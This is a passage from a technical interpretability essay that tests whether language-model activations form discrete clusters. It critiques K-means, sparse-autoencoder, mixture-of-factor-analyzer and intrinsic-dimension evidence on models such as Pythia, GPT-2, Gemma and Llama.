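A codebook of a few thousand vectors can explain most of the variance in activations, the usual measure of recovery. In an informal weekend experiment, Heimersheim ran K-means on Pythia-70M, a small language model with activations of 512 numbers. With 4,096 or 16,384 centroids, a single centroid per activation explained 72–87% of the variance at two middle layers. Scaling the centroid separately for each token helped only slightly. SAEs with equally large dictionaries often explained more than 90%, but some of the simpler ones did no better than K-means, even though they used many features per token.

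On a logarithmic plot, the K-means and SAE scores fall roughly on one line. If activations came from a short list of states, we would instead expect one label to recover nearly all of an activation and further active entries to add little.

### A correction and a replication

The first version of the result was more striking. It put K-means at up to 90%, a level that only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched. Other researchers then found two problems. The variance calculation did not subtract the mean, which turned out to matter little. The larger problem was that the K-means scores and the published SAE scores used different definitions of unexplained variance:

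$$\frac{\sum_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1N\sum_i\frac{\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2}{\|x_i-\bar x\|^2}.$$

The left-hand formula is the ordinary FVU, which gives more weight to activations far from the mean, while the right-hand formula weights every token equally. Suppose 99 ordinary activations each lie at squared distance 1 from the mean, and a code reproduces each with a squared error of 0.4. One massive activation lies at squared distance 1,000, and the code reproduces it with a squared error of 1. The left-hand formula then gives 3.7% unexplained and the right-hand formula 39.6%. The corrected comparison uses the left-hand formula for both methods.

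Another researcher tried to replicate the result, first on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids. One label explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active features. On Pythia-70M, the researcher then got only 60%, or 72% with the original, uncorrected formula, so some disagreement remained.

Heimersheim's published code for Pythia-70M takes the raw activations at all positions, including the first, from 3,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. It shuffles all 384,000 activations, fits on 100,000 of them and scores another 100,000. This is a weak held-out test because the scored activations come from the same sequences as the fitted ones, and each sequence contributes an average of 33 activations to the fitting set. The reported results also include a fit on a million activations, which the code does not cover.

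The short description of the GPT-2 replication doesn't specify the layer, the text, whether the data included the first token, whether the activations were rescaled, or whether the fitting and test activations were separate. Each of these could change the score by more than the eight-point difference between K-means and the SAE.

### What the missing 13% costs

Taking the GPT-2 figures at face value, a 12-bit label is enough to pick one of 3,072 centroids ($\log_2 3072\approx 11.6$) and recovers 87% of the variance. If the residual is an evenly spread Gaussian, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-2, each halving of the FVU takes 384 bits, so going from 13% to 1% takes $384\times\log_2 13\approx 1{,}420$ bits, more than a hundred times the length of the label. This is an upper limit, since a residual concentrated in fewer directions would need fewer bits.

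The SAE explains much more variance than K-means, but it saves few bits once the residual is also encoded. Choosing 32 features out of 3,072 takes about 253 bits. Encoding their strengths at 7 bits each, as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example, takes another 224. Reducing the unexplained variance from 5% to 1% takes up to 892 more. The total is about 1,370 bits, compared with 1,430 for K-means. Neither total includes the codebook.

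Recovering 87% of the variance with few bits is possible even if the activations have no clusters. Suppose all of that 87% lay along a single direction, with the other 13% spread evenly over the rest. Sending the coordinate along that direction with about 8 bits would then reduce its error to the same level as in each other direction at a total FVU of 1%. A 12-bit label would have no advantage over that coordinate. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from one with thousands of real states.

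### K-means on data without structure

K-means can also explain variance in data with no structure when it is scored on the points it was fitted to. Suppose there are 100,000 points and 16,384 centroids, with 16,383 of the centroids placed on the points farthest from the mean and the last at the average of the remaining points. Those 16,383 points then have zero error. Because they are the farthest from the mean, they account for at least their proportional share of the variance, so this codebook explains at least 16% of it. The best K-means solution explains at least as much. This holds for any data, including pure noise.

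New points give a completely different answer. Shannon's rate-distortion theory sets a limit on any code, however clever. For a Gaussian with equal variance in each of $d$ directions, a codebook with $K$ entries leaves at least

$$\mathrm{FVU}\ \ge\ K^{-2/d}$$

unexplained on average. With $K=16{,}384$ and $d=512$, the limit is $2^{-28/512}\approx 0.963$. The codebook that explains at least 16% in sample can't explain even 4% of new points from the same source. In practice it would probably explain almost nothing, because each centroid averages about six unrelated points and a seventh has no reason to lie nearby.

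With a million fitting points, the guaranteed in-sample share falls to 1.6%. Memorization is therefore a serious problem for the smaller fit. It is a minor problem for the larger fit only if the million activations are close to independent, and activations for tokens from the same document are not.

In the discussion of the result, Heimersheim said that random data had tentatively scored about the same as the activations, 70–85%, but warned against trusting this because the code for that run was unchecked. If the random data came from a 512-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, a score that high is impossible on new points and far above what one would expect on the points used for fitting. Either the run had an error or the variance was not equal in every direction.

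A 14-bit code can explain most of the variance in data without clusters if one direction holds most of that variance. Delisle and Tan found that in Pythia-70M, on Wikipedia text, PC1 holds about 82% of the variance at one of the layers in the K-means test. Consider a Gaussian with 82% of its variance along one direction and 18% spread evenly over the other 511. An ideal 14-bit code would use about 5.6 bits to reduce the error in the first direction to the level of the others. The remaining 8.4 bits, divided among all 512 directions, would reduce the error very little. The code would therefore explain about 82% of the variance, compared with under 4% for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

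The right comparison is therefore random data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix and $z$ as a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one can generate it as

$$x_{\text{random}}=\bar x+\Sigma^{1/2}z .$$

Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations keeps everything that PCA can detect but has no clusters. If K-means scores 85% on the activations and 84% on the Gaussian data, nearly all of its success comes from the uneven variance. A large gap on new documents would be evidence of further structure, but not necessarily of discrete states, since a curve or a few very long vectors could also produce a gap. One should at least remove the massive activations before computing the covariance, because a single centroid can reproduce a thousand nearly identical ones, whereas a Gaussian spreads their variance over all the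 points.

### Splitting the error along PC1

Delisle and Tan's content FVU shows how much of a score such a dominant direction accounts for. Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the error of one reconstruction. With $v_1$ and $P_\perp$ as before, the parts of the error along PC1 and outside it are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

$$\|e\|^2=(v_1^\top e)^2+\|P_\perp e\|^2 .$$

The variance of the activations splits in the same way. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of it, averaging the errors and dividing by the total variance gives

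$$\mathrm{FVU}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} .$$

An SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99.888% of the variance. Expressing the reconstruction error as a share of the variance outside PC1, rather than of the total, therefore multiplies it by nearly 900. Delisle and Tan found that their sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance in this model but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

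The table gives their results for nine models. The FVU scores come from 200,000 tokens of the WikiText test set, and the splice costs from 256 validation sequences. Each SAE has four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and uses at most 64 features per token.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
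| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the best reconstruction by FVU but the worst by content FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the worst by FVU. The rise in perplexity from splicing the reconstructions into the models follows neither ranking. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-largest rise in perplexity, about 19%. Gemma-2-9B's perplexity rises by about 8%, although its content FVU is almost twice Pythia-70M's.

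The same correction makes the K-means scores hard to interpret. In Pythia-70M, a code that reproduced only PC1 would explain about 82% of the variance, which is within the 72–87% range for K-means. If PC1 had the same share in Heimersheim's data and K-means captured all of it, then even at the best score of 87%, the centroids would have recovered only 28% of the remaining variance. But the texts were different, and nobody seems to have computed content FVU for these centroids.

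For GPT-2, the K-means score of 87% is below the 97% that PC1 alone captures in Delisle and Tan's data. Almost all of PC1's share comes from the massive activation at the first position, and it falls to 4% without that position. One centroid for the first token should therefore have pushed the K-means score well above 90%. The replication probably left out the first token, rescaled the activations or used a different layer. If it left out the first token, its 87% would be much stronger evidence for compressibility than the same figure on raw activations.

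Leaving out the first token doesn't solve the problem in every model. It lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B. A small number of tokens can also greatly change an SAE's measured error. One set of published SAEs for Qwen3-8B was trained after its developers removed activations with extreme norms. On all tokens, one of these SAEs, at layer 18, had an FVU of 23% but a content FVU of about 2,080%, so its reconstruction outside PC1 was far worse than using the mean. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, both figures were about 33%.

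Another option, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, is to send PC1 as a separate number and have the SAE encode only the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the content FVU from 33.0% to 21.8% and the splice cost from 0.115 to 0.065. An SAE with 63 features plus PC1 kept 99.4% of the improvement in content FVU, so the gain did not come from sending an extra number. Instead, the standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 features to reproduce PC1 whenever a token had a very large norm. In the other models, the bypass lowered the content FVU by only 1–5%, so massive activations do not explain most of what these SAEs miss.

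### Fixed directions against chosen features

If activations filled a flat subspace with no more than 64 dimensions outside PC1, an SAE with 64 active features would have no advantage over PCA. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with fixed PCA, which keeps the same 64 directions throughout, and with their adaptive version, which keeps the 64 coordinates with the largest squared values for each token. These are the content FVUs:

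| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 52.8% | 22.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% |

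These scores come from activations in the SAEs' training set, so the comparison is not a held-out test. For the SAEs, the largest gap between the two tables is only 1.4 percentage points, for Qwen-2.5-7B, and in several models the SAE did slightly better on the test text. An SAE of this size evidently can't memorize much when trained on five million activations. PCA can memorize even less, because it learns only a few hundred directions from a million activations.

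The SAE's advantage is too large to be an artefact of the split. It rules out a flat subspace with only 64 further dimensions, and it shows that choosing from a learned dictionary works much better than choosing from the PCA directions. But the three methods' descriptions differ in length. In GPT-2, fixed PCA needs no bits to specify which directions it uses, adaptive PCA needs about 313 to specify its 64 coordinates, and the SAE needs about 445 to specify its features. An even comparison would give fixed PCA another 445 bits, enough for about 64 more coordinates at 7 bits each.

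More features per token reduce the error further, but slowly. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten training runs per setting, Delisle and Tan obtained a median content FVU of 18.3% with 32 active features, 14.9% with 64 and 11.3% with 128. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 64 active features lowered the error from 14.9% to 13.1%. The error does not level off across these few settings.

Going from 32 to 64 features adds more bits than it saves. The lower error saves at most about 115 bits on an evenly spread Gaussian residual, while specifying the larger set of features takes 192 more bits and their strengths take another 224. A better code might exploit the fact that some features often occur together, but it would need to save at least about 300 bits to make up the difference.

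Much larger dictionaries give similar results. For the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan tested published SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 32–35 were active per token. The smaller dictionary left 37.8% of the content variance unexplained (content FVU) and the larger left 32.5%, so quadrupling the number of features removed about a seventh of the error.

### Clusters with their own directions

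A compromise between a single centroid and a global set of directions is to divide the activations into clusters and fit a separate PCA to each. This would work well if activations lay on curved regions, because a small piece of a curved region is nearly flat. It would also work if activations for different subjects lay in different subspaces.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a compact code on activations from GPT-2's layer 7. They sampled 120,000 activations for fitting and 30,000 for testing from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. K-means divided the fitting set into 256 clusters, and PCA found 16 directions within each. The resulting code recovered 84.0% of the variance in the test activations, compared with 74.5% for ordinary PCA with 256 directions.

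The method that scores 84.0% reconstructs each activation from up to 16 of the 256 local subspaces, each with 16 coordinates. It can therefore use 256 coordinates per activation, the same number as the global PCA, and it also chooses which subspaces to combine. That makes it closer to an SAE whose features come in groups of 16 than to a list of states. Scoring reconstructions from a single cluster, which need only one label and 16 coordinates per activation, would test the strong claim much better.

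The choice appears to be worthwhile. Specifying 16 subspaces out of 256 takes about 83 bits, while reducing the unexplained variance from 25.5% to 16.0% saves up to 258 bits on the residual, again assuming it is Gaussian and evenly spread. The larger codebook, with 4,096 directions instead of 256, adds about 24 bits per activation if each number takes 8 bits and the codebook is shared across a million activations. So the local directions capture a regularity that global PCA misses, unless the improvement comes from fitting and testing on activations from the same documents. Dalili and Mahdavi do not mention keeping those documents separate, and a cluster with an average of 469 fitting activations could easily reflect the subjects of a few web pages.

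Massive activations can't explain the result. If the scores included the raw first token, PC1 alone would explain about 97% of the variance, and PCA with 256 directions would explain more than 74.5%. The activations must have been filtered or rescaled somehow, so the 84.0% is probably closer to a content score than to the totals for raw activations.

Far fewer directions are enough for a narrow subject. In the same layer, 14 PCA directions explained 90% of the variance for prompts built around temporal terms, and 33 did so for prompts built around geographical terms. Part of this reduction must come from the prompts themselves, because controlled sentences vary much less than web pages. Still, the results are consistent with each kind of content varying along a modest number of directions, while the whole collection needs hundreds.

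Dalili and Mahdavi's main proposal, an autoencoder called SASA, builds on that picture. It selects whole groups of directions, where an ordinary SAE selects single features. In one comparison, SASA and a TopK SAE each had 12,288 directions, which SASA divided into groups of six. They were scored on how well their reconstructions preserved GPT-2's predictions, with 100% for the original activations and 0% for replacing them with zeros. With 60 coefficients, SASA scored 97.3% and the TopK SAE scored 99.2%.

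Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of coefficients is in principle unfair to SASA, because SASA needs fewer bits to specify which coefficients are used. Selecting ten groups out of 2,048 takes about 88 bits, whereas selecting 60 features out of 12,288 takes about 543. But the results also allow a comparison at about equal total length. At 7 bits per coefficient, SASA with 60 coefficients needs about 508 bits, and a TopK SAE with 30 needs about 510. The TopK SAE still scored higher, with 98.7% against SASA's 97.3%. Sparse single features were therefore a better compact code for GPT-2's activations in general, although SASA may well give a better account of individual concepts, such as the months of the year, which is what it was designed to do.

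### Stored keys and values

Engineers look for short descriptions of a model's internal vectors partly to save memory. While generating text, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at every layer, so that later tokens can attend to that token and copy information from it. On long texts, this key-value cache can take up more memory than the model itself.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual-stream activation by rescaling it and applying fixed matrices. Many models also rotate the key by an angle that depends only on the token's position. If the activations at a layer fell into 4,096 tight states, one 12-bit label would therefore be enough to recover both the key and the value. Compressing the cache also comes closer to a full test of the strong claim than splicing at one layer does, because it affects every layer at once.

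Codes that work in practice use far more than one label. Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in its cache at each of its 32 layers. *CommVQ* (2025), by Li and colleagues, describes each vector as a sum of entries from learned codebooks. It reports good results at 2 bits per number and only a small loss of accuracy at 1 bit. Even at 1 bit per number, the code uses 2,048 bits per token at each layer, about as many as 171 12-bit labels. For unstructured Gaussian data, a code of that length would leave at least 25% of the variance unexplained. Either the learned codebooks exploit some regularity or the model tolerates large errors in its cache, and quite possibly both.

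A method that learns nothing from the data gets surprisingly close. *TurboQuant* (2025), by Zandieh and colleagues, rotates each vector at random and then rounds every coordinate to a fixed set of levels. It reports no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a marginal loss at 2.5. This method would work equally well if no two vectors were alike, so good predictions from a compressed cache are not evidence of repeated states. Comparing how many bits a learned codebook and random rotation need for the same loss in predictions, on the same model and with new documents, would be more informative. The two papers' headline figures suggest that the learned codebook saves one or two bits per number, but they come from different tests. The strong claim would require a total of only 12 bits per layer, or about 0.006 bits per number.

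## Separate clusters or continuous regions

A list of centroids can reconstruct activations accurately even if the activations have no clusters. Take points spread evenly along a line of length 1, cut the line into $K$ equal segments, and replace each point with the middle of its segment. The variance of the points is $1/12$ and the average squared error is $1/(12K^2)$, so

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{1}{K^2}.$$

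If points are spread evenly along a line, dividing the line into ten equal segments and replacing each point with its segment's centroid explains 99% of the variance, even though the line has no gaps. The ten centroids are a good code for the points, but they are arbitrary, because using eleven segments would give eleven different centroids and a slightly better fit.

### What gaps would look like

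If the clusters are real, few activations should lie between neighbouring centroids. One can check this by projecting the activations of two clusters onto the line through their centroids and looking for a dip in density between the centroids. K-means with $K=2$ on a single bell curve puts its centroids about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the density is highest halfway between them. Two bell curves of equal size and width produce a dip only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

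This check needs activations that were not used to fit the centroids. Suppose someone randomly divides 100 activations into two groups of 50, and each activation consists of 768 independent random numbers with variance 1. Each group's average includes its own members, so projecting them onto the line through the two averages separates the groups. With $n$ activations per group and $d$ dimensions, the projected averages are about $\sqrt{2d/n}$ standard deviations apart, or 5.5 in this example. A plot of the projections would show two humps with almost nothing between them, while new activations from the same source would form a single hump.

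If the clusters are separate, a method that chooses the number of clusters should also keep returning about the same number as the data and the largest allowed $K$ grow. Different methods should agree too. On points spread evenly along a line, K-means and a density method such as HDBSCAN would disagree, because K-means divides the points into $K$ groups even when there is no gap where HDBSCAN could separate them.

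### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Real activations might combine the two pictures, with separate regions and continuous variation inside each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a model of this kind, called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It describes each activation as the outcome of three steps:

1. Choose one of $K$ regions, region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and start at its centroid $\mu_k$.
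2. Move away from the centroid along a few directions that belong to this region. They are the columns of a matrix $W_k$, and the vector $z$ holds the distance to move along each.
3. Add a small amount of independent noise $\epsilon$ to every dimension.

Together these give

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\epsilon .$$

Fitting the model means finding the centroids, directions, probabilities and noise level that make the observed activations most likely. For a given activation, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it came from each region:

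$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid \mu_k,\,W_kW_k^\top+\Psi)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid \mu_j,\,W_jW_j^\top+\Psi)}$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and $\Psi$ holds the noise variances. The assignment is soft, so an activation can belong 60% to one region and 40% to another, but it is almost always close to all or nothing because small differences in fit add up over thousands of dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, if one region fits each dimension just 1% better than another, with errors about the size of the noise, the odds in its favour are about $e^{11.5}$, or 100,000 to 1. A confident assignment is therefore no evidence of a gap between regions, since activations in a single continuous cloud divided into pieces would also be assigned confidently, except very close to the borders between pieces.

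Dalili and Mahdavi's code could combine up to 16 clusters for one activation. MFA in effect uses a single region, so it better tests whether one label and a few coordinates are enough.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They initialized each MFA from K-means centroids and trained it on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

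GPT-5-mini then labelled a sample of the regions as narrow or broad, using 25 typical texts from each. A narrow region covers one word or fixed phrase. For example, one region in Llama covers the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues, government commissions and registers of historic places. A broad region covers a theme, such as film genres, and its directions separate fantasy from television and crime. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions in Gemma, but most regions in Llama were still broad at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalization and attention may contribute to this difference between the models.

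Broad themes also extend over several regions. For each of 670 regions, GPT-5-mini judged whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. For example, regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions lie near each other. We would expect this whether the model had cut a continuous area into pieces or found separate clusters with related ones close together. Shafran and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen regions, which makes the 61% harder to judge.

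### Do the regions matter to the model?

Two sets of experiments tested whether the regions are useful for changing a model's behaviour. Localization experiments look for the part of an activation that carries one piece of information, such as the continent a city is in. The researchers replace that part with the corresponding part from another prompt, then check whether the answer changes accordingly. For these tests Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs on the task's own prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for facts about cities and 100 or 250 for multiple-choice questions. They also trained a single factor model, which has directions but only one region. DAS is a method that learns its directions from labelled examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers on validation prompts:

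| Task | PCA | SAE | Single factor model | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | same as MFA | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | same as MFA | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 35.0 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 34.8 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

In Gemma, the centroids alone were enough to reach the same scores on the facts about cities, and the single factor model did equally well without any regions. The same information is therefore available both as a choice of region and as continuous coordinates, so these scores don't establish that the model stores the facts as a choice of region.

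On multiple choice, the single factor model scored far below MFA, which Shafran and colleagues take as support for regions. But PCA, which also has no regions, came close to MFA on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The single factor model may have failed only because it had at most 50 directions. When MFA used only centroids, its score on Gemma dropped from 80% to 39%, so position within a region matters for this task.

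Steering experiments moved an activation towards a centroid, replacing $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$, and had the model continue the text "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations on fluency and how well they matched the region's description. On Gemma, centroids had about twice the median score of SAE features. On Llama, they scored about a third higher, except at layer 8. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

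The steering results show that a centroid is a meaningful place to move an activation to, but this would also be true in a continuous cloud, where the average activation of texts about superheroes would still lie among the activations of those texts. When Shafran and colleagues added the centroid instead of moving towards it, the mean score fell from 0.24 to 0.124. They conclude that centroids represent absolute positions. But every centroid includes the overall average activation, so adding a centroid also pushes the activation in that direction. Adding only the difference between the centroid and the overall average would have been a fairer comparison.

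### Does the number of regions settle?

The number of regions in an MFA is the experimenter's choice. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, uses the same method with 9,000. If there were a natural number below 32,000, the reconstruction error should have levelled off before that point. Shafran and colleagues measured the error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, for MFA and for K-means, and describe diminishing returns beyond 8,000 regions. However, going from 1,000 to 8,000 is three doublings, while going from 8,000 to 32,000 is only two. Their figures imply these falls in squared error per doubling:

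| Layer | K-means, 1,000 to 8,000 | K-means, 8,000 to 32,000 | MFA, 1,000 to 8,000 | MFA, 8,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.6% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 4.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

The K-means error doesn't level off. The gain for MFA slows slightly at two layers and by more than half at Gemma's layer 18. Llama's layer 8 is missing because its errors have only one significant digit.

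On a smooth region, the error falls as $K^{-2/m}$, so a fall of 5% per doubling corresponds to $m\approx 27$ dimensions. K-means therefore behaves roughly as it would on a continuous region with 20 to 30 dimensions. It would also behave this way if there were many real states, some common and most rare. Words are the obvious candidates for these states. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, so 32,000 centroids would be too few to give each token its own, and we would not expect the error to level off yet.

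In all four layers, an MFA with 1,000 regions and ten coordinates within each had about the same error as K-means with 32,000 centroids, or a lower one. The ten coordinates take more bits than the five that a 32-fold longer list of centroids adds to the label, so this result doesn't show that the MFA gives a shorter code. But the ten directions, out of 2,304, removed about a quarter to a third of the K-means error, and they would hardly have helped if activations sat in tight clusters with only random noise around the centre.

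The solution also depends on the initial centroids. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to choose them. After training, the average distance between centroids was 72 with random vectors, 108 with K-means and 144 with randomly chosen activations. K-means gave the best fit, so some of the difference reflects poorer solutions from the other two methods. Still, if the clusters had wide gaps between them, it should have been easier to find the same ones from different starting points.

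### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the set an activation lies. A curve through 768 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however much it bends. Most estimates rely on distances to nearest neighbours. In a region with $m$ dimensions and even density, the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. To reach twice as many neighbours, one therefore has to go $2^{1/m}$ times as far, which gives

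$$m\approx\frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2n}/r_n)},$$

where $r_n$ is the distance to the $n$-th nearest neighbour. If the 64th neighbour is at distance 10 and the 128th at 10.35, the estimate is about 20.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports that the intrinsic dimension of activations is 1–3% of the number of dimensions available, in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For the smallest GPT-2, this would be 8 to 23 dimensions out of 768. The paper hypothesizes that the activations at each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold. This is hard to refute as stated, because a model that accepts texts of limited length has a finite number of possible activations, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. The evidence therefore has to come from the measurements, but a low intrinsic dimension doesn't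 show whether the activations form one connected region or separate clusters. A thousand separate 15-dimensional clusters would give the same estimate as one connected 15-dimensional region, provided each activation's neighbours came from its own cluster.

The estimates themselves have known problems. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, say that one widely used estimator tends to give values that are too low in high dimensions, and that another is sensitive to noise at short distances. They also cite a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that common estimators do not track the true dimension. Part of the difficulty is that neighbours are far away in high dimensions. Among 10,000 points spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the 128 nearest neighbours of the central point extend to about 80% of the ball's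 radius, so an estimate based on them is hardly local.

Osman and colleagues found that the choice of words can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. They compared nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 activations of each and distances to 128 neighbours. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. When the researchers limited each group to 25 different words, with 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

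The explanation lies in where the neighbours come from. The first sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns, or about four activations per noun, so most of the 128 neighbours had to be other nouns. It contained only about 43 prepositions, with some 230 activations each, so all 128 neighbours could be the same preposition. The estimate for nouns described how different words are arranged, while the estimate for prepositions described how one word varies with its context. For $N$ activations divided equally among $n$ words, Osman and colleagues predict that the switch begins when

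$$n=\frac{N}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours. With 10,000 activations and 128 neighbours, this is 78 words. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it held in all eight models they tested, with two different estimators.

### Clusters that restate the word

This formula works only if activations of the same word lie closer to one another than to activations of other words. Osman and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B. They took Wikipedia passages that each ended in a noun and recorded the activation of the final token. With $m$ passages per noun, they counted how many of each activation's $m-1$ nearest neighbours belonged to the same noun.

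In the early and middle layers, close to 100% of neighbours had the same noun, whether the sample contained 25 different nouns or 5,000. In the later layers the share fell, most of all in samples with many nouns, and reached about 20–40% by the end. With 5,000 nouns, random neighbours would match about 0.02% of the time.

A share of exactly 100% would mean that every activation is closer to all other activations of its own word than to any activation of another word. This condition is much stricter than a good K-means score, and meeting it is evidence of separate groups. However, the result comes from equal samples of selected nouns. Separation could be weaker for the function words, word fragments and rare terms that also appear in running text.

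That words form groups is not surprising, because the residual stream starts with a vector that depends on the token. In a simple version, an activation is the sum of a word part $e_w$ and a context part $c$:

$$x=e_w+c .$$

If the word part has variance $E$ and the context part has variance $C$, the average squared distance between two activations is $2C$ for the same word and $2C+2E$ for different words. If $E=C$ and the context part is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, squared distances within a word have a standard deviation of about 14% of their average. The average squared distance between different words is twice as large, or about seven standard deviations higher. The activations therefore form a clearly separate group for each word and vary continuously with context within each group.

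A cluster label that only repeats the word adds nothing to the text. A fair test of a codebook would compare it with a table that stores the average activation of each vocabulary token. The variance splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[x\mid w]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid w)\big],$$

where $w$ is the token. The table of averages accounts for the first term. Only a reduction in the second term would show that the labels describe a state of the model beyond the word it has just read.

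The narrow regions in Gemma look like word clusters of this kind. The broad regions in Llama seem to conflict with them, but the two findings are compatible if one MFA region can contain several small word clusters. With 32,000 regions for 128,000 tokens, many tokens have to share a region, and the one for film genres contains "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance". A broad region may therefore have gaps inside it. The late-layer decline in Qwen3-8B suggests that words matter less towards the end, perhaps because the last layers arrange activations by what comes next, though Osman and colleagues leave the reason open.

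### Density clustering of whole sentences

Results differ for activations averaged over a sentence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentence averages from gpt-oss-20b unassigned. The main analysis then used K-means, partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. Because the two methods disagree, the 12 K-means clusters fail one of the tests for real gaps.

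The cluster labels are still informative. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences where the model settled on an action, but only 5.9% of sentences at comparable positions in the same decisions. Dividing a continuous region into 12 parts can produce such a difference, just as postcodes can predict income even when no empty land separates them.

Despite this result, single tokens could still fall into separate states, because averaging over a sentence can hide them. The sentences had about 15 tokens on average. If every token were in one of 12 states, the average over 15 tokens could take about 7.7 million values, depending on how often each state occurred. A sample of 25,000 such averages could easily look like a continuous cloud. The study also reduced the averages to 100 dimensions before clustering, which is still too many to detect dense regions easily with 25,000 points. All the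 sentences came from a single task, in which the model navigated a small grid. The 77.1% is therefore weak evidence for a continuous region, and it mainly shows that K-means clusters of sentence averages need not be separate.

### A case with a known answer

Nobody knows what states an ideal predictor of English would need, so it is hard to say which geometry a language model should have. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial data for which those states can be calculated. The data came from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. The transformer receives only the tokens, so the best it can do is track the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

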